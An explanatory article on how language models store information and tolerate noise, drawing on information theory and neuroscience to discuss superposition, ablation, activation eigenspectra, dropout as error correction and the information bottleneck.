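# How language models encode information and tolerate noise: analyses from information theory and neuroscience

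## Information, redundancy and noise inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its developers can inspect every number inside it, but they cannot tell from those numbers what each part contributes or how much damage the whole can take. Two older sciences have dealt with similar problems. Information theory, which Shannon founded in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), measures how much information a signal carries about its source and how much of it survives noise. Neuroscience infers what a brain does from recordings of many cells and from the effects of lesions. Researchers now apply both to language models to study how a model stores information and why disturbing it often changes its output so little.

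### One pass through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model then assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is any list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one place in the network. The activation that researchers study most is the residual stream after a given layer.

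Each layer makes two additions to the stream. The attention heads come first. A head scores the current token against itself and every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. Keller and Eisenmann give the word "bat", whose vector may at first carry features of both animals and sport; after attention, an earlier "baseball" can leave only the sport. Then comes the MLP block, which works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function (these numbers are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original width. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer $l$ computes for token $i$

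$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Each head and MLP block only adds to the stream, so the final scores are a sum of one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the original token vector (leaving aside some rescaling steps). "Deleting a head" therefore has a clear meaning. The stream also has a fixed width, and everything one layer passes to later layers has to fit into it, so it is natural to think of the stream as a communication channel.

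### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify the value of a random variable:

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. If a model gives three candidate next tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the entropy of its prediction is 1.5 bits.

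Mutual information is the number of bits by which the entropy of $X$ falls once $Y$ is known: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$. Let $X$ be a fair coin toss that someone reports over a bad line, and let $Y$ be the report, which is wrong 10% of the time. Before the report, the listener has 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards, the listener is 90% sure of the result, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the report provides 0.53 bits of information. It provides less than 0.9 bits, even though 90% of reports are correct, because the listener does not know which ones are wrong.

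KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose an intact model gives two next tokens 50% each and a damaged copy gives them 75% and 25%. The divergence of the damaged prediction from the intact one is 0.21 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.19 bits, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, which makes it a convenient measure of how much an experiment harmed a model's output.

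Entropy is harder to measure for activations than for coin flips, because activations are long lists of continuous numbers. To estimate it, researchers have to sort the numbers into bins or assume a shape for their distribution, and different choices can give quite different answers.

### What protection against noise costs

The bad line above is a noisy channel, and the simplest defence is to repeat everything. MacKay (2003), whose textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* is a standard introduction, works through the case. The sender transmits each bit three times, noise flips each transmitted bit with probability $f$, and the receiver takes a majority vote. The vote fails if two or three of the copies flip, which happens with probability

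$$3f^2(1-f) + f^3.$$

At $f = 0.1$, the error rate is 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%, down from 10%, but the message is three times as long. Reaching the error rate of one in $10^{15}$ that a good disk drive needs would take about sixty repetitions.

Repetition is a crude code. A Hamming code adds three check bits to every four message bits. Each check bit records whether the sum of a certain group of message bits is even or odd, so the pattern of failed checks identifies any single flipped bit. This code transmits much faster than triple repetition but leaves about 7% of bits wrong at the same noise level. Shannon proved that near-perfect reliability does not force the transmission rate towards zero. Every channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which some code can make the error probability as low as one likes. For the channel that flips 10% of bits, the capacity is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ message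 bits per transmitted bit, the same 0.53 as in the coin example. A good enough code working on very long blocks therefore needs to send only about twice the length of the message, rather than sixty times.

Still, protecting a message against noise always uses some capacity. Three bits can form eight different strings, but the repetition code uses only two of them, 000 and 111. The receiver can recognise an error because the sender never uses the other six. A network could do something similar if it used only a few well-separated patterns of activation and pulled slightly wrong ones back to the nearest, but it could then distinguish fewer things. Correction also requires a suitable decoder, because three copies of a bit give no protection if the receiver reads only the first.

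### More features than dimensions

Storing more information is a competing use for a network's spare capacity. Many researchers think of an activation as a sum of features, each representing one concept and having its own direction in activation space. Word vectors gave early evidence for this, since subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these directions to store more features than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, an active feature causes a small false signal along the directions of other features, which is called interference.

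Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to show when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and then tries to recover the list as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With three equally important features and two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. The features are then like three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a clock face, pointing at twelve, four and eight. When only the twelve o'clock feature is on, reading along its own arrow gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −1/2 because the arrows are 120 degrees apart. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the network recovers the list exactly.

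When the features at twelve and four o'clock are active together, their arrows add up to a single arrow pointing at two o'clock. Each feature then reads 1/2 instead of 1, so the code fails. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in 0.7% of cases, by the same formula that gave the errors of the repetition code. Packing is therefore worthwhile when features are rare, but when they are common, the network in these experiments keeps the most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. A network without the ReLU never gains from superposition because it cannot filter out the interference.

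Five features in two dimensions form a pentagon, whose neighbouring arrows are only 72 degrees apart. Their interference is positive and the ReLU alone does not remove it, so training also produces a slightly negative $b$ that cuts off small signals. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks can store features in superposition and also perform simple computations on them, but said it is unclear which of these findings extend to real networks.

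Storing more information conflicts with protecting it from disturbance, as a toy experiment shows. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained networks of the same design to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Thirty of the features were strong and 70 were weak, with a thirtyfold difference in amplitude. Some networks trained on clean inputs alone, and others on an equal mix of clean inputs and inputs with a disturbance chosen to do the most harm. Training on the mix made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while training on clean inputs alone kept all 100 at the two highest levels. This result depends partly on the design, because the disturbance was a tenth of the average input's length and so larger than any value a weak feature could take. The experiment does not show where language models settle between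 storing more and protecting what they store.

If superposition is common in language models, single neurons will rarely have a single meaning, so researchers need another way to find features. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The SAE then reconstructs the activation by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero number, scaled by that number. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately while keeping few entries active. People often find these entries easier to interpret than neurons, but they are only candidate features, and the set is not unique. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs trained independently on the same model can disagree on individual features, although the regions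 of activation space that the features span are more stable.

### Lesions and small pushes

Two kinds of experiment are common in this field. The first, ablation, switches off a part of the model or replaces its output with something uninformative, such as its average over many texts. Replacing an attention head's output with zero can do more harm than replacing it with the average if later layers depend on a constant that the head always supplies. The second kind leaves every part in place and adds a disturbance to one activation, $x' = x + \epsilon d$, where $d$ is a direction of length 1 and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the disturbance. The direction may be random, or it may point along an SAE feature or towards the activation from another text. In both kinds, the rest of the model runs as usual, and the experimenter compares the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the intact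 model, typically by KL divergence.

Neuroscientists have long done both, and their methods carry over to language models. Artificial neurons, like biological ones, take a weighted sum of their inputs and respond nonlinearly, and in both systems the information is spread over many units. An analysis built for recordings of hundreds of cells at once needs only a table of each unit's response to each stimulus, which is easy to get from a language model. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that a tool applies as long as the network does not violate the tool's assumptions, whether or not the network works like a brain. Researchers have adopted the lesion method too. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes comparing the errors of damaged language models with those of people with brain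 damage, on the reasoning that similar errors are evidence of related computations.

Most of the practical obstacles disappear in a model, where an experimenter can see every unit at once and alter any of them to any degree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the measurements are exact and the experiments perfectly reproducible. Neuroscientists don't have this kind of access even to a worm. Lindsay concludes from this that when an explanation of a network fails, researchers can't blame an unrecorded brain region, and the analysis itself may be at fault.

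In both neuroscience and language model research, disabling a component can give a misleading picture of what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain song region disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying it causes only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect overstates the region's own role. In language models, ablation can instead understate a component's role, so a small effect does not prove that an attention head was doing little. Hu and colleagues note that after a head is ablated, later parts of the model often make up for some of the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. This compensation happens within the same pass and without any change to the model's weights, whereas the bird takes time to recover.

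### Three meanings of redundancy

People who study neural networks use "redundancy" for at least three different findings: the same information can be read from more than one part of the network, the activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than there are neurons, and deleting a part has little effect on performance. The word is best kept for the first finding, repeated information, while "removable" is a clearer word for parts that can be deleted with little effect.

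These three properties are easy to confuse because they occur together in the repetition code. The three copies of a bit always agree, so all the variation lies along one line between 000 and 111. Any copy gives the message, and without noise, losing one copy does no harm.

Concentrated variance, duplicated information and removable parts do not always occur together. If two independent neurons have variances of 99 and 1, then 99% of their total variance lies along a single direction, but the low-variance neuron may carry the only copy of the bit that decides the next token. Two heads may both carry the information that the subject of a sentence is plural, but if later layers use only one of them, deleting that head makes the model get the verb wrong even though a copy of the information survives. A head that matters only for French can be removed without affecting any test on English text,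 even though the information it carries may exist nowhere else in the model.

Neuroscientists can distinguish a part that has a backup from a part that does nothing by silencing it both alone and together with its possible backup. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to keep a planned movement in mind during a short delay. Both halves of the brain show activity that predicts the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Each half could evidently restore the other, which the experimenters could not have established by silencing only one. The equivalent test for a language model is to delete attention heads in pairs as well as singly, which can require a lot of compute because a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs.

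## What the spectrum of activation variance says about the code

A layer's activations vary more in some directions than in others. Researchers record the activations for many inputs and find the direction in which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are called principal components, and the variances along them form the layer's eigenspectrum. The repetition code has all its variance along the first component, while three unrelated bits have equal variance along three components. A steep eigenspectrum might therefore indicate that many neurons carry the same information, and a flat one might indicate that every neuron adds something new.

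In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) made an early attempt to turn this idea into a measure of redundancy. They treated each layer of a network as a noisy channel and calculated how much information it could carry. They then used a method from neuroscience to look for signs of redundancy in the spectra of an image network and one language model.

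### A power law in the visual cortex

In 2019, neuroscientists published recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were looking at 2,800 natural images. The variance of the $n$th component fell roughly as $1/n$. This is a case of a power law,

$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-a},$$

with an exponent $a$ near 1. (Marshall and Kirchner include the minus sign in the exponent, so their −1 corresponds to $a = 1$.) A larger exponent means a steeper spectrum. In a layer with 1,000 components, the first ten hold 17% of the variance if $a$ is 0.7, 39% if it is 1 and 78% if it is 1.5.

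An exponent of 1 is special because it lies near the border between smooth and non-smooth codes. In a smooth code, a small enough change in the stimulus always causes a small change in the response. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, use a simple model that shows where the border comes from. The stimulus is an angle $\theta$, and the $n$th pair of components responds with $n^{-a/2}\cos n\theta$ and $n^{-a/2}\sin n\theta$. Later pairs respond more weakly but change faster. If the angle shifts by a tiny amount $d\theta$, the $n$th pair moves by $n \cdot n^{-a/2}\, d\theta$, and the squared movement of the whole population is

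$$d\theta^2 \sum_n n^{2-a}.$$

As the number of components grows, this sum stays finite only if $a$ is greater than 3. When the stimulus can vary in $D$ independent ways, many more slow components come before the fast ones, and the threshold falls to $1 + 2/D$. Natural images vary in so many ways that the threshold is close to 1. The mouse cortex therefore seemed to spread its activity over as many dimensions as smoothness allows.

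Two papers from 2025 complicate this account. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) found that two exponents fit the mouse data better than one, with the later components falling off faster than $1/n$. That makes the code considerably lower-dimensional than the first analysis suggested. Tatsukawa and Teramae, for their part, proved that a non-smooth code need not lose any information. Write $S$ for the sum above, $\sigma_1^2$ for the noise in the stimulus and $\sigma_0^2$ for the noise in each neuron. The Fisher information, whose inverse is the smallest error variance that an unbiased decoder can achieve, is then

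$$I = \frac{S}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2 S}.$$

As $S$ grows without limit, $I$ approaches $1/\sigma_1^2$, the most that a noisy stimulus allows. The decoder only has to rely on the slow components and give little weight to the fast ones. In their account, brains stay at the border because a flatter spectrum uses more energy without adding information.

Steeper spectra are still somewhat associated with robustness. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that macaque visual cortex also has an exponent near 1, though this was measured from only 166 neurons, and that more robust image networks match the cortex's spectrum better. But given the 2025 proof, a flat spectrum in a language model does not by itself show that its code is fragile.

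### How tightly a layer can pack features

Marshall and Kirchner first asked how many features a layer could hold if nothing disturbed it. Suppose that each feature is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity), independently of the others, and otherwise takes a random value that needs $H$ bits. To describe one feature, the code must state whether it is zero, which takes as many bits as the entropy of a coin with bias $S$. It must also state the value, which takes $H$ bits but is needed only a fraction $1-S$ of the time. If one neuron also carries $H$ bits, the smallest possible number of dimensions per feature is

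$$R = 1 - S + \frac{1}{H}\left(S\log_2\frac{1}{S} + (1-S)\log_2\frac{1}{1-S}\right).$$

For a sparsity of 0.9 and 16-bit values, the term in brackets is 0.47 bits. This gives $R = 0.1 + 0.47/16 = 0.13$, so one dimension can hold nearly eight features. At a sparsity of 0.99, it can hold about 66. Specifying which features are on adds little to $R$ at this precision, so $R$ is roughly $1 - S$.

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues learned a packing close to this curve. They depart from it where they keep one geometric arrangement over a range of sparsities and then jump to the next. In a replication, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found two such jumps. Superposition began when the share of active features fell to about 59%, and at about 25% the network no longer placed features only in opposite pairs.

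The match is weaker evidence for optimal coding than it looks. The formula describes a lossless code, but the toy networks lose information whenever two features collide, and a network that tolerates errors can pack features more tightly than $R$ allows. The formula also permits a decoder of any complexity, while the toy networks have to decode with one matrix and a ReLU.

### Why an optimal code could be unreadable

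A perfectly efficient code may be very hard to interpret. Marshall and Kirchner support this with a task from cryptography. The network receives a prime $p$, a number $g$ and a secret exponent $x$, and must output $g^x$ modulo $p$, the remainder when $g^x$ is divided by $p$. With $p = 11$, $g = 2$ and $x = 4$, the answer is 5, because $2^4 = 16$ leaves a remainder of 5. The answer is easy to compute even for very large numbers. Recovering $x$ from the answer is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a fast way to solve it on ordinary computers when $p$ is large and well chosen.

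An optimal code keeps only the bits the task needs, so the network's final layer would contain nothing about $x$ except the answer. Anyone who could decode $x$ from that layer in reasonable time could also solve the discrete logarithm problem. The same argument applies to other functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

The argument shows that unreadable optimal codes exist, but not that language models have them. Someone interpreting this network could also work around the problem, because earlier layers still hold $x$ and the final layer represents the answer to the task. The example does rule out a general method for quickly recovering the inputs from any efficient code. Marshall and Kirchner expected real networks to be somewhat easier to read, because networks that have to cope with noise need redundancy in their codes.

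### What dropout does to capacity

Their example of noise is dropout, a training method that sets a random fraction $D$ of a layer's neurons to zero on each pass. If each neuron carries separate information, every dropout layer destroys a fraction $D$ of what reaches it. After $N$ layers, a capacity that started at $C$ has shrunk to

$$C(1-D)^N.$$

With error correction, the capacity can stay near $C(1-D)$ at any depth. For a dropout rate of $D = 0.2$ and ten layers, the network keeps 11% of its capacity without correction and about 80% with it.

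The proof starts with a single 16-bit neuron. Suppose that the code never uses the value zero. A zero then always means that dropout has erased the value, so the next layer can distinguish erased values from transmitted ones. It receives the full value with probability $1-D$ and nothing otherwise, so the neuron transmits almost exactly $(1-D) \times 16$ bits on average. Excluding zero loses about 0.00002 bits. No code can exceed $(1-D) \times 16$ bits, because that is the capacity even of a channel that marks every erasure.

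Extending this to many layers requires the further assumption that each layer fills in the missing values from the surviving ones and re-encodes the message before the next round of dropout. The theorem implies that a suitable code exists, but not that a layer with a matrix and a simple nonlinearity can do the decoding or that training would find the code. To test whether this is possible, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to pass its input through many dropout layers and estimated the mutual information between the input and each layer. In the trained network, this information did not decay exponentially with depth.

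### The spectrum of an image network

Mutual information is difficult to estimate in large networks, and the spectrum seemed to offer an easier way to detect redundancy. Marshall and Kirchner reasoned that a maximally redundant code would have a step-shaped spectrum, with some components in full use and the rest at zero, while a code without redundancy would use all components equally. For codes in between, they estimated that a layer of $m$ neurons with a power-law spectrum of exponent $a$ loses about $a\,m\log_2(m/e)$ bits compared with the densest code. For 1,000 neurons of 16 bits each and an exponent of 1, that is about 8,500 of 16,000 bits. The estimate is about twice too large because the derivation makes the number of distinguishable values proportional to the variance instead of the standard deviation.

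The main experiments used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. It was based on ResNet-18, a standard image network, and trained to reconstruct the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The exponent of its spectrum was slightly above 1 in the first layers, about the same as for natural images, then fell below 1 in the middle layers and rose well above 1 in the last ones. Marshall and Kirchner concluded that the code was fairly redundant in the first and last layers and denser in the middle.

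They then trained versions with different dropout rates. More dropout generally gave steeper spectra, and a rate of 20% was enough to bring the exponent close to 1, the value in mouse cortex. In the middle and late layers, higher dropout also made the spectrum look more like a step, which they took as a sign of an error-correcting code. They did not identify the code, but the drop was more gradual than the step they had predicted, so they suggested that the network had learned a partly nonlinear code.

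A steeper spectrum under dropout can come from extra copies of features or from the network representing fewer features, since both concentrate variance in fewer directions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network represents, and found that dropout reduces superposition. The paper contrasts this with the claim that noise forces neurons to take on several meanings through redundant coding. The two results can both be true, because copies of one feature take up space that another could have used, but we can't tell from the spectrum alone how much of the change comes from copying features and how much from losing them.

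Dropout is also less relevant to language models than it used to be. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) point out that GPT-2 used a rate of 0.1 and that none is reported for recent open models such as LLaMA. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout, and those without it did better. One method of editing stored facts also succeeded more often in a smaller model trained without dropout. They hypothesize that dropout leads a network to keep several independent copies of a fact. Any redundancy in current models must therefore come mostly from other sources.

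### Random projections and GPT-2 XL

Marshall and Kirchner also looked for smoothness directly. They showed the autoencoder a film of a dot moving in a circle, used random weights to combine each frame's activations into three numbers (a random projection), and plotted these numbers as a path. A smooth code should turn the dot's steady motion into a smooth path. The paths were jagged in early layers and became smoother in later ones, roughly where the exponent passed 1. Networks with more dropout also produced smoother paths, and their random projections retained more information about the image.

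The formula that Marshall and Kirchner give with this result does not explain it, because the proof replaces the path's speed with its distance from the origin. They measure jaggedness as half the squared speed along the path and equate its average with half the sum of all the variances, which is finite in an infinitely wide layer only if $a$ exceeds 1. But that sum reflects the overall size of the path, which does not determine how smooth it is, so the link between exponent and smoothness remains an observation about one autoencoder.

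They studied the language model GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its exponent was below 1 at every depth, so its spectrum was flatter than that of the visual cortex. They interpret this to mean that the model's code is dense and not smooth.

They then tested whether random projections of its activations are interpretable. GPT-4 read texts on which a projection was active and wrote an explanation of what the projection responded to. Another model used the explanation to predict the projection's activity on new text, and the explanation score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Researchers had already used this method to score GPT-2 XL's single neurons. The neurons' average score was fairly high in the first layers, fell until about two-thirds of the way through the model and then rose. Random projections showed the opposite pattern, scoring highest in the layers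 where single neurons scored lowest.

This would fit a model whose middle layers spread each concept over many neurons, because a mixture of neurons could then be easier to describe than any one of them. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the neuron scores came from the earlier study and Marshall and Kirchner had to use a different model for the predictions. They also report explaining only the ten activation patterns per layer with the highest peak activity, which could raise the projections' scores.

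### Can the spectrum reveal redundancy?

Inferring redundancy from a spectrum can lead to overestimates or underestimates. The spectrum is computed from the covariance matrix, which measures only how pairs of neurons vary together. For example, if the third of three bits is 1 exactly when the first two differ, the possible strings are 000, 011, 101 and 110. If these are equally common, every pair of bits is uncorrelated and the spectrum is flat. Yet any two bits determine the third, so the code can restore any single bit that dropout erases. The Hamming code also has a flat spectrum when all messages are equally likely. A network could protect its activations with such codes, and its spectrum would still show no redundancy. The step that Marshall and Kirchner looked for appears only when the extra neurons are weighted sums of the others.

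How much this matters probably depends on the network. Linear methods do not seem to have missed much in the mouse data. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* used a nonlinear method to estimate the dimension of the recordings and got about 150, similar to a linear estimate.

Language models also need their low-variance components. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing gets about 25%, by either removing the highest-variance components or keeping only those.

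| Model | Intact | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

The models could do this task without the ten strongest directions, and those ten were useless on their own. The models relied on the many weak directions, which look unimportant when the spectrum is steep.

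A third difficulty is that the exponent depends on which part of the spectrum is fitted. Marshall and Kirchner fitted a line to components 10 to 50, out of as many as 1,000. The theorem about smoothness concerns the far end of the spectrum, and a fit to the early part applies there only if one power law covers both. The mouse data now seem to require two power laws, and *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) also found two exponents in each hidden layer of a trained network. For transformers, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives exponents of about 1.2 to 1.3, whereas the exponent for GPT-2 XL is below 1. Both the models and the fits differ, so it is hard to tell whether the codes differ too.

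One advantage of leaving out the first nine components is that a few extremely large activations don't dominate the fit. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) found that in a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, a single direction carries 99.5% of the variance because of such activations, which are normal in healthy language models. A measure dominated by the first component would describe that layer as almost one-dimensional.

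Even a network with the expected steep exponent may not have learned a redundant code. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) proves that, for a class of simple nonlinearities, a layer with random weights has the same exponent as its input. The neuroscientists had checked for this by removing the images' own power law, and the mouse spectrum kept its shape. The autoencoder's first layers had the same exponent as natural images, so their apparent redundancy may come from the images. The effect of dropout is better evidence of a learned code, because the spectrum changed while the images stayed the same. To show that a network corrects errors, however, researchers would need to disturb an activation and check whether later layers remove the disturbance.

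### How spectra change during training

Later studies examine many stages of training instead of a single finished model. They often summarise the spectrum by its effective rank, a number of dimensions equal to $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits when each component's share of the variance is treated as a probability. Four equal components have an effective rank of 4. Three components with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 have an entropy of 1.5 bits and an effective rank of about 2.8. The entropy itself, called matrix-based entropy, is also used to measure compression.

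Li and colleagues tracked the last layer of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, through pretraining. The training loss fell steadily, while the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. In a short first phase, activations collapsed onto a few directions and the models produced repetitive text. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold, and the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. In the third phase, the variance concentrated in fewer directions again, the match with phrase frequencies levelled off, and the models made most of their gains in accuracy on factual questions.

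A small linear model reproduced this sequence when some tokens were much more common than others and the activations had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. When either condition was missing, the final concentration disappeared. So a spectrum may steepen because the model has to represent many rare tokens in a limited number of dimensions, even without noise. For models trained without dropout, this seems a more natural explanation than protection against errors.

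Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, changed the spectrum too. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1, the effective rank rose during training on example answers and again during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. After that last stage, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. Li and colleagues suggest that the narrower spectrum goes with less varied answers, and they describe their findings as mainly correlational. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the spectra of weight matrices, by contrast, form during pretraining and hardly change afterwards.

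Two models can also perform equally well with different spectra. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained models of up to 3.57 billion parameters with different batch sizes (the amount of text per update) and found that their activation spectra differed systematically at the same loss. A flatter tail early in training predicted that a run would need less text to reach its target, with a rank correlation of 0.97 within families of 12-layer models and 0.95 in larger ones. The predictive components ranged from 100 to 200 in the smallest models and from 400 to 800 in the largest, all beyond the range that Marshall and Kirchner fitted. The correlation was strong only in the deepest layer tested, and in early and middle layers it was weak or changed sign.

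Width, too, mainly affects the tail. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, varied the number of neurons in the MLP blocks of LLaMA-style models with 70 to 250 million parameters. In their fits, doubling the width roughly doubles the effective rank. The participation ratio, which also counts dimensions but gives more weight to the strongest components, grows by only a third to a half. Extra neurons thus mostly add directions with little variance, though the SciQ test suggests these can still be useful.

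Wang's experiments show that a damaged model can have a higher effective rank than a normally trained one. Qwen3-0.6B, trained for 1,000 steps on the same eight examples, ended with a 75% higher loss on other text than a normally trained copy, and an effective rank of 329 compared with the copy's 175. Marshall and Kirchner's interpretation would imply that the damaged model had the less redundant code and used its capacity better. An excessive learning rate also caused damage, but a related rank measure then fell if Wang first subtracted the average activation, and rose in two of three runs without that subtraction. Wang also built an alarm that responded to changes in either direction. It detected every kind of damage, but it did so before the loss on held-out text revealed the problem in only one of nine tests.

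## How much language models compress, layer by layer and against human categories

The eigenspectrum measures how widely activations vary, but not what that variation represents. A layer could spread its activations over hundreds of directions that are useless for predicting the next token. Theories of compression address this by comparing the information a representation retains with the information the task requires. The best known is the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000.

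### The information bottleneck

Call the input $X$, the target of the prediction $Y$, and the network's representation of the input $Z$. The ideal representation minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z).$$

The first term penalizes every bit that the representation retains about the input, and the second rewards every bit it retains about the target. The best representation retains nothing if $\beta$ is very small, but if $\beta$ is large, it retains everything relevant to the target and still drops the rest. For example, a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs could discard information about the wallpaper behind the animal.

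In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks approach this ideal in two phases. First $I(Y;Z)$ rises as the network fits its data, and then $I(X;Z)$ falls as the network discards irrelevant detail. The second phase was meant to explain why networks perform well on new data. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks in 2017. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2019 papers that challenged the theory. Saxe and colleagues found that the compression phase can come from the network's type of nonlinearity, and Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks can generalise without compressing.

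Much of the dispute is about measurement. A network without randomness gives the same activation $Z$ every time it receives the same input $X$, so $H(Z \mid X) = 0$ and $I(X;Z) = H(Z)$. If different inputs always give different activations, the activation identifies the input, however close the activations are. $I(X;Z)$ then equals $H(X)$ in every layer and at every stage of training. If the inputs vary continuously, this value is infinite, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits. Binning the activations treats nearby ones as equal, which gives finite values that change across layers and during training.

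Binning alone can create a compression phase. Suppose that four equally likely inputs give a neuron the weighted sums −1, −0.4, 0.4 and 1. The tanh function, which maps every number to between −1 and 1, turns them into −0.76, −0.38, 0.38 and 0.76. These outputs fall into four different bins of width 0.5, so the measured information is 2 bits. If training makes the weights five times as large, the outputs become −0.9999, −0.96, 0.96 and 0.9999. They occupy only the two outer bins, so the measured information falls to 1 bit even though all four outputs still differ. A ReLU has no upper limit, so growing weights push its positive outputs further apart instead.

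### Different prompts, different activations

Prompts are discrete, so the information in them is finite. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a language model almost never maps two different prompts to the same activation. This holds even though several of the model's components can map different inputs to the same output. Normalisation, for instance, removes differences in overall scale.

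Nikolaou and colleagues' proof treats the distance between two prompts' last-token activations as a function of the model's weights. If every component of the model is smooth enough (analytic), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. They rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. Randomly initialized weights therefore have zero probability of being in the zero-volume set, and gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume into it. So with probability one, any two different prompts up to the maximum length have different last-token activations, both before and after training.

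The exact mutual information between prompt and activation therefore equals the entropy of the prompt throughout training, so it cannot show a compression phase. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models, where different prompts produce the same activation. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two last-token activations was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last, both far above their collision threshold of one millionth.

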